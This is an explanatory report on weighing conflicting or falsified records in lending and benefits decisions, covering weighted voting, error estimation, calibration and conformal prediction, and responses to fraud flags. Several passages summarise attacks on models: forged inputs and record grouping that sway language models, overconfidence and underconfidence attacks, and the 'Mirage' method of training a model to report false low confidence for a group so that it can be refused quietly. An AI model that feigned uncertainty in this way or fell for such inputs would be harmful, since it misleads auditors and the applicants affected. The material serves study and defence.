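Many honest people can't provide a signed record. Their university may have closed, their employer may pay in cash, or they may have fled a country whose institutions the lender doesn't recognize. A university can issue a signed version of an old diploma only if it still has the records.

Checking a record with its source does not always help. Some pensioners' records in the UK's National Insurance database have gaps. A query to the database would only return the same gaps, and a pensioner's decades-old papers might be the best evidence of the missing years.

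Some features of the new systems should reduce the problem. W3C's guide includes barcodes as a way to carry credentials, so a person may not always need a smartphone. Estonia's information system authority (RIA) says in its guidance, *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, that using the EU wallet will be voluntary and that people can still identify themselves with an ID card or a mobile phone service. But proving who you are is easier than proving what you earned or studied, and a voluntary wallet gives little protection if lenders and employers stop accepting other evidence.

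There seems to be no good estimate of how many honest people would be refused if lenders required signed records. Suppose that among 1,000 applicants, 10 submit forged payslips and 50 honest people can't get signed ones. A lender that refused everyone without signed payslips would stop the 10 forgers but also turn away the 50 honest people.

Wider use of signatures could also make people without a signed payslip look more suspicious. Suppose that 500 honest applicants lack one today because few employers offer them, and that 10 forgers lack one too. The forgers are about 2% of that group. If signing spreads until only 50 honest applicants lack a signed payslip, and there are still 10 forgers, the forgers are about 17%. Each of those 50 people would face more doubt than before, even though nothing about their own records had changed.

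## How should conflicting records be weighed against each other?

A lender can hold several authentic records that disagree. Suppose the applicant in the loan example states an income of $4,200 a month, bank deposits also come to $4,200, and the employer's payroll feed lists $3,100. To decide, the lender needs the probability that the income is at least $3,444, the lowest income at which the loan meets the 36% limit, rather than the exact income.

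### Adding up the evidence

Suppose past cases show how often each kind of record is right about this yes-or-no question: 70% of the time for applicants' statements, 90% for bank deposits and 95% for payroll feeds. A source's odds are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so the payroll feed's odds are 19 to 1 (0.95 / 0.05). If the sources make their errors independently, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes gives each source this weight, where p is its reliability:

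log(p / (1 − p))

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving this in 1982. Each record adds its weight if it favours "yes" and subtracts it if it favours "no".

| Record | Reliability | Odds | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicant's statement, $4,200 | 70% | 2.3 | +0.85 |
| Bank deposits, $4,200 | 90% | 9 | +2.20 |
| Payroll feed, $3,100 | 95% | 19 | −2.94 |
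| Total | | | +0.10 |

If "yes" and "no" were equally likely before the lender saw any records, a total of 0.10 means odds of 21 to 19, or a probability of about 53%, that the applicant qualifies. A simple majority vote would also favour the applicant, by two to one, but would not show how close the case is.

The starting odds matter too. If 80% of the lender's applicants really earn enough, the odds start at 4 to 1 and the same records give 82%. Berend and Kontorovich point out that a decision maker can easily estimate the starting odds from data, so independence is the only truly restrictive assumption.

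The result is also sensitive to how reliable each source is. If the payroll feed were right 97% of the time instead of 95%, the 53% would fall to 39%. The lender would need to check nearly 500 cases to know the feed's reliability to within two percentage points.

A single reliability figure also doesn't show which direction the errors run. Applicants who lie to get a loan overstate their income. Suppose 98% of those who qualify claim enough income, and so do 58% of those who don't. Applicants are still right 70% of the time on average, but a claim of $4,200 multiplies the odds by only 1.7 (0.98 / 0.58), and the 53% becomes 44%. A claim below the limit would be strong evidence that the applicant doesn't qualify, at 21 to 1, because people rarely lie against their own interest.

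Florida uses similar logic for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to a decision table from the Florida Department of Children and Families, when an office has no electronic data, it accepts a client's statement that their income is over the limit but asks for proof if they say it is below.

### Two records from one author

The weight given to the bank deposits is justified if the lender gets the figures from the bank. If the applicant uploaded the statement, they could have edited it to match an invented salary. Without the statement, the probability that the applicant qualifies is about 11%.

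Ignoring the uploaded statement is the most cautious choice, but many such statements are presumably genuine. Suppose a fifth of them simply repeat the applicant's claim, and the rest are as reliable as the bank's own figures. A matching statement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3.3 instead of 9, giving a probability of 29%. Even if only one in twenty were copies, the probability would be 43%.

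Counting the same source twice can also hurt an honest applicant. Suppose the lender treats a tax record showing $3,100 as another independent source with 95% reliability. The probability falls from 53% to 5.5%. But if the tax office copied the figure from the employer's wage report, an employer that under-reports wages would have caused both errors. The tax record then adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 53%.

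Several records from one source can provide more evidence than a single record. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much more for three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. They are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, and one if they are copies. They are worth 1.7 if the correlation between the reports being right is 0.3, and about 1.3 if it is 0.6. Counting each source once is therefore correct for copies but discards evidence in other cases.

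### Estimating reliability when the truth is unknown

A lender that verifies some files can estimate each source's reliability by counting how often it was right, but estimates from small samples are unreliable. If a payroll feed was right in all 20 checked cases, its estimated reliability would be 100% and its weight infinite, so no other evidence could outweigh it. For sources with few checks, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more modest weight, the estimated reliability minus one half. This is safer, but it can't take full advantage of a single excellent source.

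Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for cases where nobody has checked any files. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), it gives each source a table of error rates, with a separate rate for each possible truth, and assumes that the sources err independently once the truth is fixed. The software might begin by taking the majority answer in each file as the truth. It then estimates how often each source departs from those answers, uses these error rates to recalculate the probable truth in each file, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

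This works because reliable sources tend to agree. If a source's reliability is p, its edge is e = 2p − 1, which is 0.4 for the applicants' statements, 0.8 for the deposits and 0.9 for the payroll feed. Two independent sources agree in a fraction (1 + e₁e₂) / 2 of files. Across many files, the lender would therefore see the payroll feed match the statements 68% of the time and the deposits 86% of the time, while the statements and deposits would match 66% of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the products of the edges, 0.36, 0.72 and 0.32, so the square of the payroll feed's edge is 0.36 × 0.72 / 0.32 = 0.81. The lender can thus work out that the feed's edge is 0.9 and its reliability 95% without knowing any applicant's true income.

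When sources give conflicting values, such as names or amounts, truth discovery weights each source by its estimated accuracy. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, used it on 877 online bookstores that often disagreed about who had written a book. On 100 books whose covers they checked, majority voting gave the right authors for 71%, and accuracy weighting raised this to 79%.

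### When the false records agree

The same agreement rates fit a second set of accuracy rates. If the three sources in the example were right 30%, 10% and 5% of the time, they would agree with each other exactly as often as before. The software therefore has to assume that sources are usually right. When half or more of them give the same false answers, that assumption can lead it to favor the wrong sources.

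A similar failure happens with fewer lying applicants when one record copies another. Suppose every applicant uploads a bank statement that repeats the claimed income. The claim and the bank statement agree in every file, and each matches the payroll feed in 68% of files. The same formula gives the claims and bank statements a reliability of 100% and the payroll feed 68%, when the true figures are 70% and 95%.

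Dong and colleagues detect copying by looking for mistakes that sources share. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Accounting for both copying and accuracy raised the share of correct results on the 100 books to 87%, and treating similar author lists as partial support for each other raised it to 89%. The most-copied bookstores were not a safer guide, since a majority vote among them alone was right only 58% of the time.

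A lender could use this method only on exact amounts, because sources that get a yes-or-no question wrong all give the same wrong answer. The method also needs sources that appear in many files, such as employers, payroll companies and mortgage brokers, whereas an applicant's own bank statement appears in only one. It might therefore expose a broker whose clients' documents keep containing the same errors, but not an isolated forged statement.

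Comparing the wording of documents is less helpful for telling independent records from copies. In a study of news reports, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that similarity software rated independent reports of an event nearly as close to the original report as rewritten copies of that report.

Checking some cases independently is the reliable way to find out which side is honest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied a manager who collects ratings from many people, most of whom may be dishonest and working together. If fewer than half are honest, the dishonest raters can imitate the pattern of agreement among the honest ones, and the manager can't identify the honest group from the ratings alone. But honest raters broadly agree, so they form one large group, and there can be only a few groups that large. The manager can rate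 a few items personally and compare each group's ratings with those. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the number of items the manager has to rate doesn't grow with the total number of items.

A lender could check a small random sample of files against the original source of each record. Those checks would show whether applicants or payroll feeds were usually right when they disagreed.

### Four conflicting detectors

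Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested how language models handle sources that contradict each other. The October 2026 study is about network security and includes no hiring, credit or benefits files. Four detection programs classified a network connection as harmless or an attack, and a language model received their answers and gave a verdict or abstained. The model had only the information it was shown about the connection, as it would when assessing an applicant's income.

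Zhang replaced the answers of up to three detectors with the same false answer, so that attacks were labeled harmless traffic and harmless traffic was labeled an attack. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when the same detectors gave false answers throughout a batch, with abstentions counted as errors.

| Method | No false detectors | One | Two | Three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 100 | 71 | 31 | 0 |
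| Dawid–Skene | 100 | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 72 | 29 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 50 | 16 | 0 |
| Fixed rule with independent check | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with independent check | 100 | 100 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with independent check | 100 | 100 | 90 | 84 |

Dawid–Skene did very well with one false detector. With two, it gave the lying pair near-certain reliability, as the theory predicts.

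The language models without a check seem to have counted detectors. When they adopted the false answer, 95% of their explanations mentioned how many detectors supported it. When they abstained on cases with false answers, 94% of their explanations mentioned the conflict, even when three of the four detectors agreed.

They also struggled when nobody had tampered with anything. On 300 connections where the honest detectors disagreed, Llama abstained 63% of the time, although Dawid–Skene and a reliability-weighted vote were both at least 99% accurate. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), by contrast, most models usually chose an answer even when they had too little information to settle a conflict and could have declined.

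### What the independent check did

Zhang's check used the raw measurements of each connection, which the false detectors could not alter. It compared them with up to 20,000 known examples of each type of traffic and found the closest type. If the detectors gave different answers, or the check's result differed from their majority answer, the fixed rule took the two leading answers and chose the one the check better supported. It abstained if the check supported neither. In the other version, a language model made the choice using the detectors' answers and the check's result.

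The fixed rule was at least as accurate as the language models until three detectors were false. The models then did slightly better because the rule abstained more often. Their advantage was statistically clear only for Qwen, and only when the set of false detectors changed from case to case.

In an earlier version of the system, the models sometimes misread the check, a mistake that software applying a fixed rule can't make. They adopted the false answer in 307 cases where the check supported the true one, and 88% of their explanations cited the check as support for the false answer.

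The check was also right every time on its own, so a system that ignored all four detectors would have scored perfectly. The main experiment is therefore weak evidence about the best way to combine sources.

In a further experiment, Zhang gave 5% to 30% of the reference examples the wrong label, which cut the check's accuracy to between 90% and 59%. When at most one detector was false, the fixed rule and the language models repeated the check's errors, even overruling four correct detectors. Treating the check as a fifth voter worked better, keeping accuracy at 98% or more. With three false detectors, the language models with the check did better, scoring between 81% and 52% depending on the share of wrong labels, while the five-way vote scored between 27% and 7%.

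These results favour weighing an imperfect check alongside the other sources when most records are true, as in ordinary lending, and letting it override them when one party may have written most of the file. Either way, the lender has to measure how often the check is wrong.

### Stronger models

The models in Zhang's study are small and old. Shao and colleagues gave newer models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable the reports were and how closely their errors were linked. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases.

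When the researchers withheld some of the numbers and described the link between the reports in words, the two models matched the exact answer in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the models no longer had all the information needed for the exact answer. Still, a lender can't count on a model to supply missing numbers, and if it has them all, a few lines of ordinary software can do the arithmetic.

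Smaller models made larger errors. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three identical copies of a report nearly as much weight as three separate reports. Telling it to count each source once made it more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the same instruction perfectly, but it made their answers worse whenever the reports weren't exact copies, because they already weighed the evidence correctly without it.

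A model can identify the more reliable source and still not rely on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models two conflicting reports, one from a source that had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and one from a source that had been right in four. They then swapped the two track records. GPT-6 Sol switched its answer every time. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no net effect on its answers.

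In some tests, models even moved towards an answer when they should have moved away from it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), versions of Gemma and Qwen did this after reading that the answer's source was right 0% of the time. Under the log-odds rule, a source that is always wrong is strong evidence against the answer it gives.

The layout of a file can also change how much a source counts. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, split 160 words from one source into four records without changing the words. This raised the probability that four small models gave to that source's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. An applicant who uploads a payslip, a letter and a bank statement might gain in the same way, so the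 lender's software should group records by author before a model reads them.

### Which records in a file are independent?

Two records are independent if no single person or error could have made both false. Records with different names and file formats can still come from the same source. Freddie Mac, a large US mortgage buyer, investigated a broker whose staff had invented employers for borrowers. According to Freddie Mac's *True Lies*, the scheme ran for more than five years and used websites and phone numbers to make the companies look real. A lender that read the payslip, visited the website and called the number might have counted three independent confirmations, although all three came from the broker's office.

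Orrick's *Fannie Mae adds new entities to fake-employer list* (2020) reports that Fannie Mae had by then warned lenders about 65 possibly fictitious employers, all in California. One warning sign in a Fannie Mae alert (2020) is an employer that uses a private email account to verify income.

Real employers may also confirm things that aren't true. In another case Freddie Mac describes, an employer told an investigator that a borrower still worked there, but the borrower then said he had left more than a year earlier.

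The table illustrates how this applies to common records.

| Record | What it may only repeat | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded payslip or bank statement | The applicant's claim | Figures sent directly by the bank or payroll company |
| Call to a number on the application | The applicant's or broker's claim | A call to a number the lender found elsewhere |
| Tax record of wages | The employer's payroll report | Deposits reported by the bank |
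| Online profile or a reference chosen by the applicant | The résumé | The university, or the past employer's personnel office |
| Caseworker's summary of an interview | The benefit claimant's statement | Wage reports from the employer |
| Bank or credit bureau's note of a death | The Social Security death file | The person, or the registrar of deaths |

The Social Security Administration falsely recorded some living immigrants as dead. A bank, a credit bureau and a benefits agency could all have shown the same death, but their records would have counted as only one source because they all traced back to Social Security's false entry. A living person at the counter should have outweighed all three.

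A check that is independent of one party may depend on another. Bank deposits are a good test of an employer's wage report, but an applicant could have a friend deposit $1,100 a month and label it as salary. The lender therefore has to decide whether it is testing for a lie by the employer or by the applicant. Its software can help by storing with each value who first reported it and where later copies came from.

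In many files, nobody has to resolve the conflict. Medicaid offices compare an applicant's stated income with electronic data, and KFF (2015), a health policy organisation, explains that a difference doesn't matter if both figures fall on the same side of the income limit. States can also accept the applicant's figure when the gap is below a set amount or percentage. A lender could use the first rule without estimating how reliable each record is. If the payroll feed listed $3,800 instead of $3,100, both incomes would pass the 36% limit and the loan decision would be the same.

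## What does a stated confidence mean when the inputs may be false?

A model might read a loan applicant's file and put the chance of repayment at 92%, based on a stated income of $4,200 a month that may be false. A lender that approves loans above, say, 85% therefore needs to know how reliable the 92% is.

### Calibration, selective prediction and conformal prediction

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 80% of applicants given an 80% chance of repaying should repay. The usual test, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence, measures the gap between stated and actual rates in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 600 applicants a 90% chance and 540 (90%) repay, and gives another 400 a 70% chance and 240 (60%) repay. The gap is zero in the first group and 10 points in the second, so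 the error is 4 points.

If 80% of all borrowers repay, a model that gives every applicant an 80% chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a lender choose between them. Selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its uncertainty is below a set limit, also requires the model to rank cases correctly. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that better calibration cannot by itself fix a bad ranking. For example, lowering every overconfident figure by the same rule leaves the applicants in the same order.

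Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that includes the correct one at a guaranteed rate. To get a 90% guarantee, a lender could take 99 past loans that it kept out of training. For each loan, it subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, then finds the 90th smallest result. Suppose that is 0.7. For a new applicant, the set then includes every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a 92% chance of repaying gets the set "repay", while one with a 60% chance gets "repay or default", which means the model isn't confident enough to single out one outcome.

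The prediction set will contain the true outcome for at least 90% of applicants on average. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) note in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that this holds however inaccurate the model is, although a poor model will produce larger sets.

All three methods assume that new cases resemble past ones. Conformal prediction makes this precise by requiring exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. Someone who writes a file in order to pass breaks that condition, because the file comes from a different process than the earlier ones did.

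Lying doesn't always make the stated confidence wrong. If 3% of past applicants overstated their income, and 3% of new applicants do so in the same way, the model's 92% confidence in repayment already reflects their defaults. The figure becomes too high when lying grows more common, perhaps because someone has started selling convincing fake payslips.

Letting a model abstain when it is uncertain offers little protection against a plausible lie. A model is most uncertain about unusual files, and a false income of $4,200 a month looks ordinary, so the lie may even raise the model's confidence.

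Asking a language model for its confidence doesn't solve the problem of false inputs. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent cannot estimate all of its uncertainty by examining itself, because some comes from its tools and surroundings. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

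### Correcting for a false record

The lender can correct the 92% if it can estimate q, the chance that the record is false:

P(repay) = (1 − q) × P(repay if the record is true) + q × P(repay if the record is false)

Suppose the applicant has a 92% chance of repaying if the income is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The corrected figure depends on q as follows:

| Chance that the record is false | Corrected chance of repayment |
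|---:|---:|
| 0% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 88.8% |
| 20% | 85.6% |
| 40% | 79.2% |

With an 85% threshold, the decision changes when q reaches about 22%. A moderate suspicion therefore wouldn't change the lender's decision in this case, and the lender doesn't need to know q exactly. For an applicant who started at 86%, a q of only about 4% would bring the figure below the threshold.

The 92% in the formula has to come from records the lender has verified. If it comes from ordinary past files, it already reflects the usual amount of lying, and the correction would count that lying twice. The lender should then adjust only for evidence that this file is more suspicious than usual.

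The 60% is harder to estimate. Lenders probably look for forged payslips mostly after a borrower has defaulted, so the false records they know about will include too many defaults. That would make the estimate too low and the correction too harsh. If the true figure were 75%, q would have to reach 41% before the decision changed. If it were 40%, about 13% would be enough.

Evidence about a record's origin changes q, the probability that the record is false. If the lender thinks 10% of unsigned payslips are false but only 1% of signed ones, a signature raises the corrected figure from 88.8% to 91.7%.

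The correction can also help an applicant. Suppose the payroll feed lists $3,100, the model gives a 60% chance of repayment on that basis, and there is a 20% chance that the employer has under-reported a true wage of $4,200. The corrected figure is 66.4%. That isn't enough for approval, but a lender that only adjusted downwards would miss the increase.

### Lies just above a known cut-off

A single value of q for everyone would be wrong, because some applicants gain more from lying than others. Applicants whose income already passes the 36% limit have little reason to inflate it, but those slightly below the limit do. If a bigger lie takes more effort or seems riskier, they will add only as much as they need, so false claims tend to collect just above the cut-off.

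Suppose each $100 income band contains 100 honest applicants, all with debt payments of $1,240. Another 40 applicants who earn too little claim incomes between $3,444 and $3,544. In that band, 40 of the 140 claims are false, so q is about 29%. If the repayment chances are the same as before, the corrected figure is about 83%, which is below the threshold. In a band around $5,000 with two false claims, q is about 2% and the corrected figure is about 91%.

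The 83% is the correct average for the band, but it is not the chance that any one applicant will repay. The 100 honest applicants each have a 92% chance, and the 40 dishonest ones each have a 60% chance. Refusing the whole band would turn away 100 honest applicants to stop 40 dishonest ones, and dishonest applicants would respond by making larger false claims.

A lender could estimate the number of false claims by counting the applicants in each band around the cut-off. If neighbouring bands contain about 100 people and the one just above the cut-off contains 140, the excess is 40. But some of those 40 may be honest people who worked extra hours or cleared a debt to qualify. The count would also miss liars who don't know the cut-off and those who claim far more than they need.

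### Prediction sets that allow for altered inputs

Ordinary conformal prediction fails quickly under attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites work in which standard evasion attacks defeated it. In tests by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, very small changes to images made ordinary prediction sets miss the right answer almost every time.

The BinCP method adds random noise to many copies of an input and measures how often each answer scores above a threshold. That share changes only slowly as the input changes, so BinCP can calculate how much an attacker could have shifted it and relax the test by that amount. If the attacker's change stays within a set radius, the hit rate holds even in the worst case.

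Keeping the guarantee when inputs may be false requires larger sets of possible answers and more computing. BinCP needs about 150 noisy copies of each small image, while earlier methods used thousands. On a harder task with 1,000 kinds of object, a leading earlier method met its 90% guarantee only by listing all 1,000 as possible answers, even with 2,000 copies of each image.

A cheaper method uses a single noisy copy. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, calculate how much an attack could reduce the hit rate, then aim higher from the start. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker can move the input by r, the target T that preserves a 90% hit rate satisfies:

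Φ⁻¹(T) = Φ⁻¹(0.90) + r/σ

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. The sets were about as large as those from BinCP with 64 to 128 copies, and processing 5,000 images took under three minutes instead of nearly six hours. But the set for a given image varied more from run to run. The guarantee is also an average over the random noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it.

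Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead calibrate on inputs that they have attacked themselves. They show that the rate stays within a band around 90%, such as 87% to 93%, for a range of attack strengths. Calibrating on stronger attacks moves the range of attack strengths upwards without widening it, and makes the prediction sets larger. The lender would therefore have to guess roughly how much applicants lie.

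### Does a forged record count as a small change?

These guarantees hold only if the change stays within a size limit, which is realistic for the smallest useful lie. The next table applies the single-copy formula to three false incomes, using the spread of annual incomes in the Lending Club data. It assumes that only income changes and that the noise is half a standard deviation.

| Claimed monthly income (true: $3,100) | Size of the lie, in standard deviations | Target needed to keep a 90% hit rate |
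|---:|---:|---:|
| $3,445 | 0.07 | 92% |
| $4,200 | 0.21 | 96% |
| $6,000 | 0.56 | 99% |

Protecting against the smallest lie seems to make predictions only slightly less useful, but the added noise itself makes them much less useful. Half a standard deviation of noise is about $30,800 a year, so the model would receive a heavily blurred income for every applicant. Since a loan has only two outcomes, a larger prediction set can only be "repay or default". Robustness therefore leaves more people without a useful prediction, most of them honest.

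A forger who invents a whole job isn't bound by the radius, so a limit on the number of changed fields would fit this case better than a limit on the size of the changes. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski study a similar limit for data made of yes-or-no entries, and their tests allowed up to one added entry and three deleted ones. Replacing one employer with another could count as one deletion and one addition. Their tests used a network of linked items, though, so how much larger the method would make the sets for loan files is unknown. With any method, a set that stays correct whatever income the applicant invents can rule out an outcome only from the other fields.

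### When applicants adapt to the rule

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, drop the limit on the size of each change. They instead measure how strongly the whole population reacts when the decision maker changes its rule, and call this sensitivity L, which is 0 if nobody reacts. In effect, L limits how many records change in response to a new rule, but each of those records can change a lot. This seems to describe forged payslips better.

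Their method retrains the model on cases collected under its latest version, repeats this until the rule and people's responses settle down, and then calibrates on fresh cases. The reaction magnifies small errors, because a slightly wrong rule changes the applicants, who then change the next rule. The lender therefore needs more data, by a factor of about:

1 / (1 − L)²

With L at 0.5, the lender needs four times as much data as it would if nobody reacted, and with L at 0.9 it needs 100 times as much. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that when L is 1 or above, no method can guarantee the hit rate in every such situation while still ruling out any answers. More data would not help then, so the lender would have to make people react less, for instance by making records harder to fake.

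In a test on a real credit dataset with simulated manipulation, ordinary prediction intervals contained the right answer far less than 90% of the time as the manipulation grew. The new method's intervals still contained it close to 90% of the time, but they were much wider when manipulation was strong.

A lender would struggle to follow the procedure. With 10,000 cases and L at 0.5, the simpler of the two algorithms needs 14 rounds of retraining, and the outcome of a loan can take years to appear. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, although the method assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcomes.

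### Invented figures and the decision to answer

A language model's confidence shows both in the number it gives and in whether it answers at all. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested whether false data affects a model's choice to answer. Twelve models were asked whether the price of an asset would be higher on a later date, which is close to a coin toss. The right choice was to decline because nobody could know, but the models could also give a probability or search the web.

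Each question came with a display of market figures. To invent a display, Aggarwal took figures for the same asset from another date and made them consistent with each other, so the model could not spot the swap. The table shows how often the models gave a forecast in 24 test cases.

| Figures shown | Forecast given |
|---|---:|
| A few figures | 24.5% |
| Full display, all real | 37.6% |
| Full display, six technical indicators invented | 38.3% |
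| Full display, everything except the asset's name invented | 36.8% |

Aggarwal also describes the first condition as having no display, but the methods section lists four figures for that condition. Either way, adding a full display made forecasts more common, and it made almost no difference whether the figures were true.

The effect varied widely between models. Three Claude models accounted for most of the average effect, with their forecast rate rising from 1.4% to 40.3% for both the real and the fully invented display. Three other models nearly always gave a forecast, regardless of the display. Four never did, although one of them mostly produced output that the software couldn't read. The effect was weak in the remaining two.

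The models' probabilities changed much less than how often they gave a forecast. In a separate run with 40 cases and real data, the models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time with no figures and 54.0% of the time with a full display, while the average stated probability moved only from 4.7 to 7.7 points away from 50%. When the models put the chance of a price rise at 55% to 65%, the price rose 35% of the time.

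A routine audit that compared only averages would miss this, because the average forecast in that run was 49.1% and prices rose in 50.6% of the cases. Expected calibration error was 0.08 when Aggarwal sorted the forecasts into five groups and 0.21 with ten, so the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how many groups to use.

Someone who reads "57%" might still understand that the forecast is little better than a guess. If we count only forecasts at least 15 points from 50%, the 54.0% falls to 7.5%. The danger is greater when software ignores the number and treats any answer as a sign that the model has enough information. In lending, an applicant who uploads more documents might make a model less likely to refer the case to a person, whether or not the documents are true. Aggarwal's results suggest this but don't test it, and repayment, unlike next month's share price, is partly predictable.

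Asking a model to first judge whether anyone could know the answer cut forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%, with no measurable harm on questions the data answered. An instruction of similar length to be thorough cut them only to 47.6%. Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline unknowable questions, but the training held only when the answer format left room to reason. It may therefore not hold for typed decision models, whose fixed answers leave no such room.

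### Attacks on the confidence figure

An attacker can target the confidence figure itself. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attacks that make a model overconfident from attacks that make it underconfident. An overconfidence attack gets a wrong answer past a rule that stops uncertain cases. An underconfidence attack makes good answers look unreliable, so people ignore them or waste time checking them. Text added to a case file can make a model underconfident, as when it pushed the confidence of typed decision models below an 85% threshold without changing their answers.

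Ledda and colleagues describe how overconfidence attacks overcame an early defence that rejected images on which slightly different versions of a model disagreed. The defence caught 96% of altered images while rejecting 1% of unaltered ones, but a later attack that also made the versions agree got past it 98% of the time. That attack needed large changes to the images, which is less of an obstacle on a form than in a photograph.

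Training a model to resist attacks can make its confidence less useful. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many forms of adversarial training on image models. Several made the models more accurate under attack but worse at ranking their mistakes as their most uncertain predictions. Such a model makes fewer errors, but a rule that refers uncertain cases to a person catches a smaller share of those errors. A lender that trains its credit model on attacked records should therefore check this ranking as well as accuracy.

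The organisation that runs the model can also create false uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid a group of applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to report low confidence for that group, then puts those applicants through slow reviews or asks for more documents until they give up, so regulators would see few refusals.

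The Mirage attack trains a model normally on everyone outside a chosen group. For that group, it trains the model towards a nearly even split that still slightly favours the right answer. On loan data, the researchers targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted home improvement loans, about 2% of the cases. They aimed for 60% confidence in the right answer, although the model was right for 94% of this group. The model's overall accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.8%. A lender that reviews any case below 85% confidence would review nearly all of this group.

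A calibration check can expose the attack, because predictions made with 60% confidence should not be right 94% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues' audit runs the model on reference cases with known outcomes and compares confidence with accuracy in each group. Among predictions near the targeted confidence level, the two differed by about 11 percentage points. The audit uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep the lender's model secret, and it took 0.42 seconds per case on this data.

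The audit works only if the reference cases include enough of the targeted people. An auditor who doesn't suspect discrimination against young applicants with low credit scores might include too few of them. Poor calibration can also have innocent causes, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not proof of intent.

A lender could also create false doubt without changing the model, by inflating its estimate of how often a group lies. If it assumes a 40% chance of falsification for applicants from a certain country, their 92% drops to 79%, below the threshold. An audit of the model alone would find nothing wrong, so the auditor would also have to compare the assumed 40% with how often random checks on that group had found a false record.

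## What should a system do when it suspects a record?

Most of the people a fraud detector flags will be honest if few records are false. Suppose that 1% of a lender's 100,000 records are falsified, and that a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 900 falsified records and 4,950 honest ones. About 85% of the 5,850 flagged people are therefore honest, even though the detector classifies about 95% of all records correctly.

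The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common falsification is. If 13% of the records were false, about 73% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If 1% were false, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct.

A flag is still useful evidence, because it raises the chance that a record is false from 1% to about 15%. A second check with the same error rates would raise that chance to about 77% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's.

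### Four responses to a flag

A lender that has flagged an application can approve it anyway, refuse it, ask for another source or pass it to a person. The best response depends on what each kind of mistake costs, and to whom. The figures here are invented. Approving a loan on a falsified record costs the lender $3,000 on average. Refusing an honest applicant costs the lender $400 in profit and costs the applicant the $500 that approval was worth in the earlier example.

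Asking for another source costs the lender $20 and an honest applicant $25 in delay. It exposes 90% of false records, but 5% of honest applicants can't supply what the lender wants and lose the loan. A reviewer costs $60, causes the same delay and sees only the original file. The reviewer spots 60% of false records and wrongly refuses 20% of honest applicants.

| Response | Average cost to the lender | Average cost to honest applicants | Total |
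|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approve anyway | $462 | $0 | $462 |
| Refuse | $338 | $423 | $762 |
| Ask for another source | $83 | $42 | $125 |
| Pass to a person | $312 | $106 | $418 |

These are averages per flagged application. A lender that counted only its own money and had to either approve or refuse would refuse. Approving is much better once the applicants' losses are counted too. Leaving the choice to the lender will therefore produce too many refusals unless the law or competition makes it take those losses into account.

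Asking for another source is the cheapest response, both for the lender and overall. It stays the cheapest overall until about 43% of honest applicants can't provide the source, which could happen if the lender insisted on signed payslips in a place where few employers issue them. The reviewer does badly here because they are assumed to see only the file. A reviewer who phones the employer is asking for another source, so their results would be closer to the row for that response.

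### When a further check is worth its cost

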